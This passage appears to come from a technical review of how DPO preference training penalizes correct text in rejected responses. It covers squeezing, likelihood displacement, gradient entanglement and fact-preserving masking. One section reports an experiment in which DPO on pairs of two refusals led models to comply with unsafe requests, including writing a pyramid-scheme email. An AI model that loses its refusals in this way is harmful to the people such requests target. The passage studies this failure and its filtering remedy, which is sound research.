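| 3 | 0.181 | 0.762 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.921 | 0.034 |

After two steps, the model's most likely answer is false. No training example mentioned *Dracula*, which gained probability because it was already the second most likely answer. These steps are much larger than a typical DPO update and leave out the fading multiplier, so the table shows which way the probabilities move but is a poor guide to how fast.

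The damage depends on the runner-up. If it were "the novel", leading to "the novel *Frankenstein*", and *Dracula* had only 0.05, the first step would make the exact string less likely but lower the total probability of a true continuation only from 0.95 to 0.94.

*The Last Man* rises at first and then falls, although the penalty never touches it directly. For a small step that penalizes token $y$, another token $i$ gains probability only if

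$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right side can't exceed the probability of the most likely token. So if the penalized token is the most likely one, every alternative gains probability. If the penalized token is unlikely and another token has a high probability, most alternatives lose probability.

A correct answer can therefore lose probability without appearing in the rejected response. Suppose the correct answer is *Frankenstein*, the model gives *Dracula* 0.70, *Frankenstein* 0.25 and *Jane Eyre* 0.05, and the rejected response contains *Jane Eyre*. One step of size 1 cuts *Jane Eyre* to 0.01, but it also cuts *Frankenstein* to 0.18 and raises *Dracula* to 0.81, so the total probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.75 to 0.82.

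### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect. They started from a general question: after a model trains on one example, how does its prediction on another change? For DPO, their answer has the form

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta\, A(\chi_o)\big[K(\chi_o,\chi_w)\,G_w - K(\chi_o,\chi_l)\,G_l\big]$$

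summed over the tokens of the two training responses. Here $\chi_o$ is the text whose continuation we are observing, and $\chi_w$ and $\chi_l$ are the chosen and rejected texts. The formula has three ingredients:

- $G$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the actual token, all times $\lambda$. It sets the strength and direction of the push.
- $K$ measures how similarly the model's parameters treat two texts, using products of their gradients. It determines how far the push spreads.
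- $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability.

The account assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland checked experimentally.

For a simple classifier with a softmax output, it is proven that penalizing one option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. Mathematical analysis also shows that, among the rest, likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. This effect tends to be stronger when the model's predictions are more concentrated or the penalized option is less likely.

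In a simulation with 50 options, the model strongly favored option 11 and gave fairly high probability to several others, including 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing option 11 moved probability to 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing option 42, which started at about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of option 11 and lowered that of every other option, including 6, 9 and 10.

The proof covers only the penalty and assumes that only the classifier's last layer is trained. In a real pair, the chosen response also affects the logits. Where the chosen biography says "London" and the rejected one says "Paris", the context is the same, so the logit for "London" rises, the logit for "Paris" falls, and the effects on all other words cancel. Squeezing requires rejected text in a context that the chosen response doesn't share, which is the case for almost everything after the first difference.

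Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from each of two common preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the training pairs, such as answers to other questions and shuffled words. These responses also included ChatGPT rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, some meant to preserve the meaning and others the format.

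Rewordings of the rejected responses also lost probability, more slowly than the rejected responses themselves but faster than rewordings of the chosen ones. The penalty can therefore spread from one string to others with the same meaning. But these rewordings keep the faults of the rejected responses as well as the true parts, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens to the true parts.

More surprisingly, almost every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. To find where the probability had gone, they followed the text of the chosen response and summed the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The probability had moved to tokens that were already the most likely, which need not be true or good.

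A further experiment applied the same DPO stage to two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B. The first had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses only, and the second on both chosen and rejected responses, which made the rejected text more likely before the penalty began. During DPO, other responses lost probability more slowly in the second copy. Before DPO, AI judges preferred the second copy's answers to the first's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 60%. This is good evidence that penalizing unlikely text causes some of the harm, though the judges compared general quality and did not check facts.

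Later work finds similar causes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle both images and text when the rejected response is easy to dismiss. The loss on such a pair is already small, but the rejected side of the gradient stays large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply.

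The penalty also has uses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effect of DPO's penalty on rejected responses from the effect of its push toward chosen ones. On data like the training set, the push toward chosen responses accounted for most of DPO's effect, and the penalty had no clear effect on the final model. On unfamiliar data, the penalty affected the result later in training, and it may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

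### Does the penalty take over?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies of DPO. The probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses outside the training data. Their argument begins with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

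$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the rejected response is a thousand times less likely than the chosen one, its derivative is a thousand times larger. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, with $\beta$ below 1, the rejected response's derivative goes to infinity and the chosen response's goes to zero.

The formula is correct but easy to misread, because training adjusts parameters, and probabilities change only as a result. Adding 0.001 doubles a probability of 0.001 but barely changes a probability of 0.5. The two derivatives with respect to log probability both have magnitude $\lambda$. Yan and colleagues find in their own appendix that the gradients on individual logits are on the same scale for both responses.

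A milder imbalance remains. As training succeeds, chosen tokens approach probability 1, so the factor $1-p$ shrinks their updates. Rejected tokens approach probability 0, which keeps the factor close to 1. The multiplier shrinks both equally, so rejected tokens account for a growing share of the remaining update.

Yan and colleagues studied this in a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were in the chosen group, four were in the rejected group and two never appeared in training. The chosen responses gained probability at first but later declined along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained. The problem was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started out fairly likely, at 0.12 each, and more severe when one or both started at 0.02.

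"Dispersion" suggests that probability spreads out, while "squeezing" means that it concentrates on the option that was already most likely. The toy model can't show which is right, because only two responses remained to receive the probability. In Ren and Sutherland's language models, it concentrated on the most likely tokens. Under either account, it can end up on text that nobody marked as better.

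### The model's own samples and other text

Both papers predict that DPO works better on responses the model wrote itself (on-policy data) than on responses from elsewhere (off-policy data). A model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so penalizing them lowers the probability of something it might have written and frees that probability for alternatives. Text from elsewhere contains more tokens that the model would rarely choose. The penalty pushes these down at nearly full strength even though they have little probability left to lose, and the main effect can be to make the model's most likely token even more likely.

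Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Baichuan2-33B. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers from the model. For off-policy text, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as rejected ones. They tried all four combinations, training for one pass:

| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change in chosen log probability per token | Change in rejected log probability per token | Full marks on MATH problems |
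|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 25.7% |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset | Baichuan | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Baichuan | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

The model assigned its own rejected answers a typical probability of about 0.70 per token, compared with about 0.32 for Qwen's. Pairs of its own answers gave the best score and hardly changed either response's probability, perhaps because two attempts by the same model share many steps that cancel. They were also the only pairs whose chosen responses became less likely, so a small drop in that probability can accompany better answers.

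Other results were less favorable to off-policy data. On a second mathematics test, the 33-billion-parameter model fell from 79.5% to 72.2% with dataset solutions and its own rejected answers, but rose to 80.2% when both responses came from elsewhere. A 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model fell from 6.0% to 3.2% on MATH with fully off-policy pairs. The combinations differ in writing style and kinds of mistakes as well as probability, so they test the explanation less directly than Ren and Sutherland's change of starting point.

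On-policy data reduces squeezing, but it can still erode factual knowledge. The facts in a model's own rejected samples are often ones it states with moderate confidence, where the direct push is large and the probability can fall a long way. The same model also writes the chosen responses and will often state the same facts there. This protects them, except for facts that tend to occur alongside errors.

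### When the arithmetic predicts erosion

A correct statement is most at risk when these conditions coincide:

- **It is missing from chosen responses.** Neither its own pair nor other pairs with similar contexts push it back up.
- **The model is only moderately confident in it.** A probability around 0.6 leaves room for a large push and a large loss.
- **Its strongest competitor is false.** Otherwise much of the lost probability may go to another wording of the same fact.
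- **The penalty lasts.** This happens when $\beta$ is small or training is long.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the larger the margin must grow before the penalty fades. The multiplier falls to a tenth of its starting value when $\beta m$ reaches about 2.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, that takes a margin of 29, which a few faulty tokens can supply. With $\beta = 0.002$, it takes a margin of about 1,470. If the whole margin had to come from a 40-token rejected response, its tokens, correct ones included, would need to lose an average of 37 units of log probability each. A smaller $\beta$ also makes the multiplier smaller at the start, but common optimizers such as AdamW rescale their updates, which largely cancels that reduction.

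Dutulescu and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002 while training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Standard DPO performed best at around 0.02 and lost almost all its benchmark performance at 0.002. A version with weaker penalties on tokens whose gradients aligned with chosen responses did not collapse, which suggests that penalizing useful tokens caused much of the damage. The benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, so the results show a broad loss of ability but not which facts the model lost first.

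Long training has a similar effect because it gives facts the model is confident about time to reach the steep part of their decline. Ren and Sutherland trained for eight passes, whereas Yan and colleagues describe a single pass as typical. Ren and Sutherland also found that the longer they ran supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses before DPO, the faster other responses lost probability once the penalty began.

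## Why can even the chosen response lose probability?

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, even the chosen responses became less likely during DPO. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has happened if training reduced the preference loss and yet the average log probability of the chosen responses fell:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) < \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

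The probability the chosen response loses has to go to other responses. This displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for example because they word the same answer differently, but catastrophic if they are much worse, such as ones that mean the opposite.

DPO's loss permits displacement because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. In an example from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium was trained for a thousand passes on 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Between the first pass and the last, the average log probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average for the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

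This pattern is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged answers, and found that chosen responses lost probability on held-out prompts too. The decline can also start later in training. In a run that *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, the chosen response slowly gained probability before losing it, while the rejected response lost probability throughout.

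### Early explanations

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues saw chosen responses lose probability when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) also suspected that similarity between the paired responses was a cause, along with limited model capacity and having many training examples. Others blamed the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

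*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that the decline is inevitable. Suppose the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Here the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over responses that the reference model writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so no model can predict the reference model's samples better on average than the reference model itself. Any change to the reference model's probabilities therefore makes its samples less likely on average. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes the assumption more plausible, because it trains the model to produce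 similar text. But the argument doesn't cover chosen responses that other models wrote, and these can gain probability, as they did in one of Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusals.

### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced displacement to the overlap between the gradients of the two responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the whole chosen and rejected responses. A small step on one pair changes those log probabilities by about

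$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\lambda\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\lambda\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen response loses probability if the inner product of the two gradients exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 3 and 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their inner product is 12. In units of $\eta\lambda$, the chosen response's log-probability then changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and the rejected one's by 12 − 25 = −13. The gap still grows by 10, so the loss falls.

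If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both responses can gain probability instead. The chosen one can't fall while the rejected one rises, because the gap between them grows by $\eta\lambda\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes it more likely that both lose probability.

Overlap is common in real data. Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. Some pairs are almost identical, including one in which both responses are "Female." A positive inner product reduces the chosen response's gain but doesn't by itself turn it into a loss. In 81.7% of pairs, the inner product was smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. For most of the others, the formulas imply that a step on the pair alone would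 make even the rejected response more likely.

A chosen response may lose probability partly because changes in probability spread to similar text. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one, while the probability of an unrelated response barely changed. If the penalty on a rejected response spreads in the same way, it could push down the probability of a chosen response that resembles it.

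### Correct text that both responses share

Yuan and colleagues also worked out which tokens of a chosen response lose probability. Take the earlier pair in which the chosen biography says that Wollstonecraft died in London, the rejected one says Paris, and all other words are the same. Their analysis predicts three effects on the chosen biography:

- The tokens before the city don't change, because their gradients cancel.
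- "London" becomes more likely.
- The tokens after the city become less likely, including the true statement that her daughter wrote *Frankenstein*.

The last effect depends on an assumption, which Yuan and colleagues took from Pal and colleagues, that the model predicts the shared tokens more confidently in the chosen context than in the rejected one. A less confident prediction has a larger gradient, so the gradient from the rejected context lowers the shared tokens' probability more than the gradient from the chosen context raises it.

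Suppose *Frankenstein* has one competitor, and its probability is 0.7 after the sentence about London and 0.6 after the one about Paris. If both contexts respond to the same changes in logits, a step of size 1 changes its log probability in the chosen biography by about

$$(1-0.7)(0.6-0.7) - 0.3\,(0.4-0.3) = -0.06$$

If London and Paris start out equally likely, "London" gains about 1, so it takes 17 such tokens after the city to make the whole chosen biography less likely. A correct statement in the chosen response can therefore lose probability. But the assumption may not hold for every shared sentence. For example, the title of Mary Shelley's novel isn't obviously easier to predict after a true sentence about her mother than after a false one.

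Yuan and colleagues tested the analysis with GPT-2 small on tweets labeled positive or negative. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. When both words were followed by "sentiment", the chosen response lost probability, and it lost more with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some identical tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1.

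The formula itself was less accurate. In both versions with endings, the chosen response lost probability even though the inner product stayed below the level at which the formula predicts a loss. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. The overlap in this experiment indicated how severe the decline would be but did not predict that it would happen.

*ChainPrune* (2026) applies the same analysis to training that prefers short chains of reasoning over long ones, after such training made models reason worse. In one of its example pairs, both chains solve an exponential equation with the same correct steps, so penalizing the rejected chain also penalizes those steps.

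### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested a simple case with a single prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeated this with up to ten prompts, and kept the runs in which the loss fell steadily.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gainers with a different meaning | Chosen token after 100 steps |
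|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable | 0.18 above its start |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | Mostly replaced by other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None notable | 0.71 above its start |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | 0.84 above its start |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable | Replaced by other forms of "yes" |
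| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | 0.86 above its start |

The drops in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, but each is the largest drop between any two points in training, averaged over runs. In four of the six combinations, the chosen token ended well above its starting probability, so those runs did not end in displacement by the before-and-after definition.

The most striking shift was temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average over the first five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to forms of "no" with a space in front. The early phase may still matter because ordinary training goes through each pair only once or a few times.

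These experiments rule out several of the early explanations as necessary causes. Displacement occurred with one example, one output token and a model of 8 billion parameters. It also occurred without the supervised fine-tuning, where the chosen response's probability fell by 0.10 to 0.99.

### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. Razin and colleagues treat these vectors as parameters that training adjusts directly, ignoring the network that produces $h$. They consider very small learning rates and describe how fast each log probability changes at a given moment in training.

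Their first theorem covers one pair of single-token responses. The chosen token does worse the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \ne w,l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term is large if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large if the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

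The second theorem shows where the probability goes. For every token $z$ other than the chosen and rejected ones, the log probability changes at a rate proportional to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$, plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose $W_z$ points most strongly along $W_w - W_l$, a direction that may have little to do with the chosen token.

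Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the unembeddings have two coordinates. The first measures how negative an answer is, and the second how much it refers to time. With these made-up vectors and probabilities, the theorems give the following rates when training starts, in units of the multiplier $\lambda$:

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate of change of log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
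| No (chosen) | (4, 0) | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Never (rejected) | (8, 2) | 0.2 | −23.4 |
| Yes | (−4, 0) | 0.2 | +29.3 |

"Never" is like a stronger "No" here, so subtracting its vector from that of "No" gives (−4, −2), which points toward "Yes". The loss improves because "Never" falls much faster than "No", but the probability goes to "Yes".

Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but the difference can also point in a very different direction from the chosen token's unembedding. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

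Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token in a single-token pair never loses probability if the hidden embedding $h$ is fixed and only the unembeddings train. In the example, "No" would then rise at a rate of 0.4. They use this proof to argue against Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that squeezing causes displacement. The objection holds for single-token pairs, but it doesn't rule out squeezing in longer responses, where the chosen and rejected contexts diverge after the first differing token.

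### Scoring pairs by their hidden embeddings

In responses with several tokens, the model predicts each token from a different hidden embedding. Let $h_{w,k}$ and $h_{l,k}$ be the ones from which it predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected responses. The third theorem says that, besides the effect of the unembeddings, the chosen response does worse the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h_{w,k}, h_{l,k'}\rangle - \sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h_{w,k}, h_{w,k'}\rangle$$

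The first sum compares the chosen response with the rejected one, and the second compares the chosen response with itself. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of them were positive on average, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

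$$S_w = \sum_k h_{w,k}, \qquad S_l = \sum_k h_{l,k}$$

The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It takes less compute because it only requires running the model over each pair once.

For example, suppose a chosen response has two tokens with hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), so $S_w$ = (2, 1) and $\lVert S_w\rVert^2$ = 5. Compare two possible rejected responses:

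- **A similar one** has three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). They sum to (3, 1), and the score is 7 − 5 = 2.
- **A different one** has two tokens with embeddings (−1, 1) and (0, 1). They sum to (−1, 2), and the score is 0 − 5 = −5.

The first pair should cause more displacement. Its score partly reflects length, since a rejected response identical to the chosen one would score 0. A length-normalized version divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length. The scores are then about −0.08 and −1.25, which keeps the order but removes most of the effect of length.

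To test the unnormalized score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, then took five subsets of 512 pairs centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of each model on each subset. For every model, ranking the subsets by score perfectly matched ranking them by degree of displacement. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in low-scoring ones.

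Neither edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed, nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets based on these measures, chosen responses became more likely.

The score partly depends on length, and a longer rejected response tends to raise it, because over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B. One of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs consisted of two tutorials on braiding hair. The chosen tutorial had 268 tokens, while the rejected one had 564 and started with reasonable advice. High-scoring pairs can therefore contain long rejected responses that are mostly sound, and penalizing a whole response of this kind covers the largest amount of correct material.

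### Rejecting one refusal in favor of another

Razin and colleagues next tested whether displacement changes what a model does. They used 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and set aside 15% for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests, each wrote two responses per request. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties.

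Ties were frequent because both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. In one such pair, Llama declined in two slightly different ways to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts.

When a refusal loses to another refusal, training penalizes a response that has no faulty part, which is the extreme case of penalizing correct content. The models became more likely to comply with dangerous requests, not just less likely to use one wording of a refusal. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs in which both responses complied, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

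Filtering by the length-normalized score prevented the harm. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 of the roughly 370 training pairs, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. For comparison, they also tried adding a supervised term that rewards the chosen response directly, and training on "gold" pairs, in which people had labeled responses from various other models and a refusal was always preferred to compliance.

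| Training | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | A larger rise than with the supervised term |

Filtering leaves few pairs to train on, which could itself limit the damage. But the filtered training clearly changed the models, because the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, apparently to other refusals.

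### Displacement is a poor measure of lost facts

Displacement can occur without harm. With filtered pairs, the chosen refusals became much less likely even though refusing became more common. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

Erosion can also happen without displacement. In the first Wollstonecraft example, DPO could make the chosen biography more likely while making her birth year less likely, and tracking the chosen response's probability would not reveal the loss.

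Displacement is more worrying when few answers are correct. Razin and colleagues cite several reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic on such tasks. The refusal experiment can't show whether the same holds for facts, because it measured whether models complied with requests, not what they knew.

### Penalties that cross from one prompt to another

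Other pairs in the dataset can also lower the probability of a chosen answer. Razin and colleagues analyzed this for single-token responses. The effect of another pair, with prompt $\tilde{x}$, chosen token $\tilde{y}_w$ and rejected token $\tilde{y}_l$, on the chosen answer $y_w$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $\langle h_x, h_{\tilde{x}}\rangle$ times

$$\mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_l] + \pi(\tilde{y}_l \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}_w \mid x)$$

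Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prompt of interest is "What is the capital of France?" and the other pair's prompt is "Where did Wollstonecraft die?", with "London" chosen and "Paris" rejected. If the model answers the question about France with "Paris" 90% of the time and "London" 2% of the time, the expression is −1 + 0.90 − 0.02 = −0.12. If the probabilities are 50% and 10%, it is −0.6. Training on the Wollstonecraft pair therefore pushes down the correct answer to the question about France, and the push is five times as strong when the model is less confident.

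The size of the effect also depends on how similar the two prompts' hidden embeddings are. Razin and colleagues found only positive inner products in the set of prompts they checked, but those prompts shared a template, and the inner product for two unrelated questions might be much smaller. The probability of an answer that appears in neither response can also change. If the second question were about the capital of Italy, training on the pair would slightly lower the probability of "Rome" whenever the model assigned "London" a higher probability than "Paris".

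## Are correct facts lost, and does exempting correct sentences save them?

If penalizing correct statements erodes them, removing that penalty should leave a model that states more of them. Masking allows this comparison by leaving selected sentences out of the training loss while keeping the prompts and responses the same.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, tried this on factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 8,046 training questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and the model wrote 32 answers to each question. A second model, ANAH-v2, labeled each sentence sound if its facts checked out or it stated no facts, and faulty if it contradicted a reference document or ANAH-v2 couldn't verify it. "Faulty" sentences can therefore include true ones that the reference doesn't mention.

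Gu and colleagues used the answer with the highest share of sound sentences as the chosen response and the one with the lowest share as the rejected response. They dropped pairs whose rejected response had no faulty sentence. To the extent that the labels are right, each remaining rejected response therefore has at least one faulty sentence, as the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning requires.

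Let $s_{w,i}$ and $s_{l,j}$ be sentences of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $a$ be a sentence's label, 0 for sound and 1 for faulty. The masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i:\,a_{w,i}=0}\rho_\theta(s_{w,i}) - \sum_{j:\,a_{l,j}=1}\rho_\theta(s_{l,j})\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_\theta(s)$ is the log-ratio of sentence $s$ given the text before it. In the rejected biography of Mary Wollstonecraft, only "She died in Paris" stays in the loss. The model still reads the sentences about her birth year and *Frankenstein* as context, but the loss no longer pushes them down directly.

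The protection covers only sentences that are entirely correct. If the biography said "Wollstonecraft, born in 1759, died in Paris", the whole sentence would count as faulty and the correct birth year would get the full penalty. Gu and colleagues expect finer-grained labels to work better but note that few models can provide them.

### Fewer errors, but how many more correct statements?

The test set had 177 questions on topics that did not appear in training. ANAH-v2 counted the sound and faulty sentences in all the answers together:

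| Training | Sound sentences | Faulty sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% |
| Plain DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44% |
| DPO with masking | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% |

Plain DPO raised the score almost entirely by removing errors. Incorrect sentences fell by 57%, while correct ones fell by 3%. The 3% drop is weak evidence of erosion because the untrained model's figures come from a single run, while the trained models' figures are averages over five runs.

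Masking produced 101 more sound sentences and 45 fewer faulty ones than plain DPO. But the number of sound sentences varies a lot with details of the training data. Gu and colleagues normally sampled the 32 answers at a temperature of 0.8 (higher temperatures make sampling more random). When they sampled them at 0.75 instead, the masked model produced 733 sound sentences and 219 faulty ones. This small change in temperature added 185 sound sentences, compared with the 101 added by masking. The scores were steadier, at 76.02% for a temperature of 0.75 and 74.24% for 1.0, though they fell to 67.96% at 0.5.

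Some methods without sentence labels also produced more sound sentences than masking. Tian and colleagues' method produced 657, though with 499 faulty ones. TDPO, a DPO variant with a token-level constraint, produced 703.6 sound sentences and 284 faulty ones. Masking scored best because its answers contained few errors, although other methods preserved more correct content.

ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so the trained models may have learned to score well on it specifically. Gu and colleagues checked for this with FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and looks for support for each one. The average answer had 5.95 correct facts before training, 5.71 after plain DPO and 5.90 with masking. Incorrect facts fell from 21.29 to 18.98 with plain DPO and 18.59 with masking. By this measure, plain DPO removed about a quarter of a correct fact per answer and masking preserved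 most of it, a much smaller difference than the one measured with ANAH-v2.

Neither measure tests the facts most at risk. The test topics don't overlap with the training topics, so training generally didn't penalize the correct statements in the test answers. The results show how preference training changed the model's general habits when answering factual questions. A more direct test would collect the true sentences from rejected training responses and check how often the model still states them.

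### Exempting only the rejected side

Mask-DPO stops penalizing correct sentences in rejected responses and stops rewarding incorrect sentences in chosen ones. Either change could explain the higher score, and Gu and colleagues did not test them separately.

Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, came closer to isolating the effect of exempting correct steps in rejected solutions. They trained on mathematical solutions and counted every step of a solution with a correct final answer as correct, so only rejected solutions had steps to exempt. Each step in their data has a score between −1 and 1, estimated by searching through possible continuations. They treated a step in a rejected solution as correct if its score was at least 0.5.

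Wang and colleagues also changed how the exemption works. Mask-DPO removes exempted sentences from the margin, which alters the multiplier $\lambda$ for all the remaining text. Wang and colleagues kept the exempted steps in the margin but blocked their gradients. A correct step then still affects how strongly the pair counts, but the loss doesn't push its probability down. They found this worked better than removing the steps.

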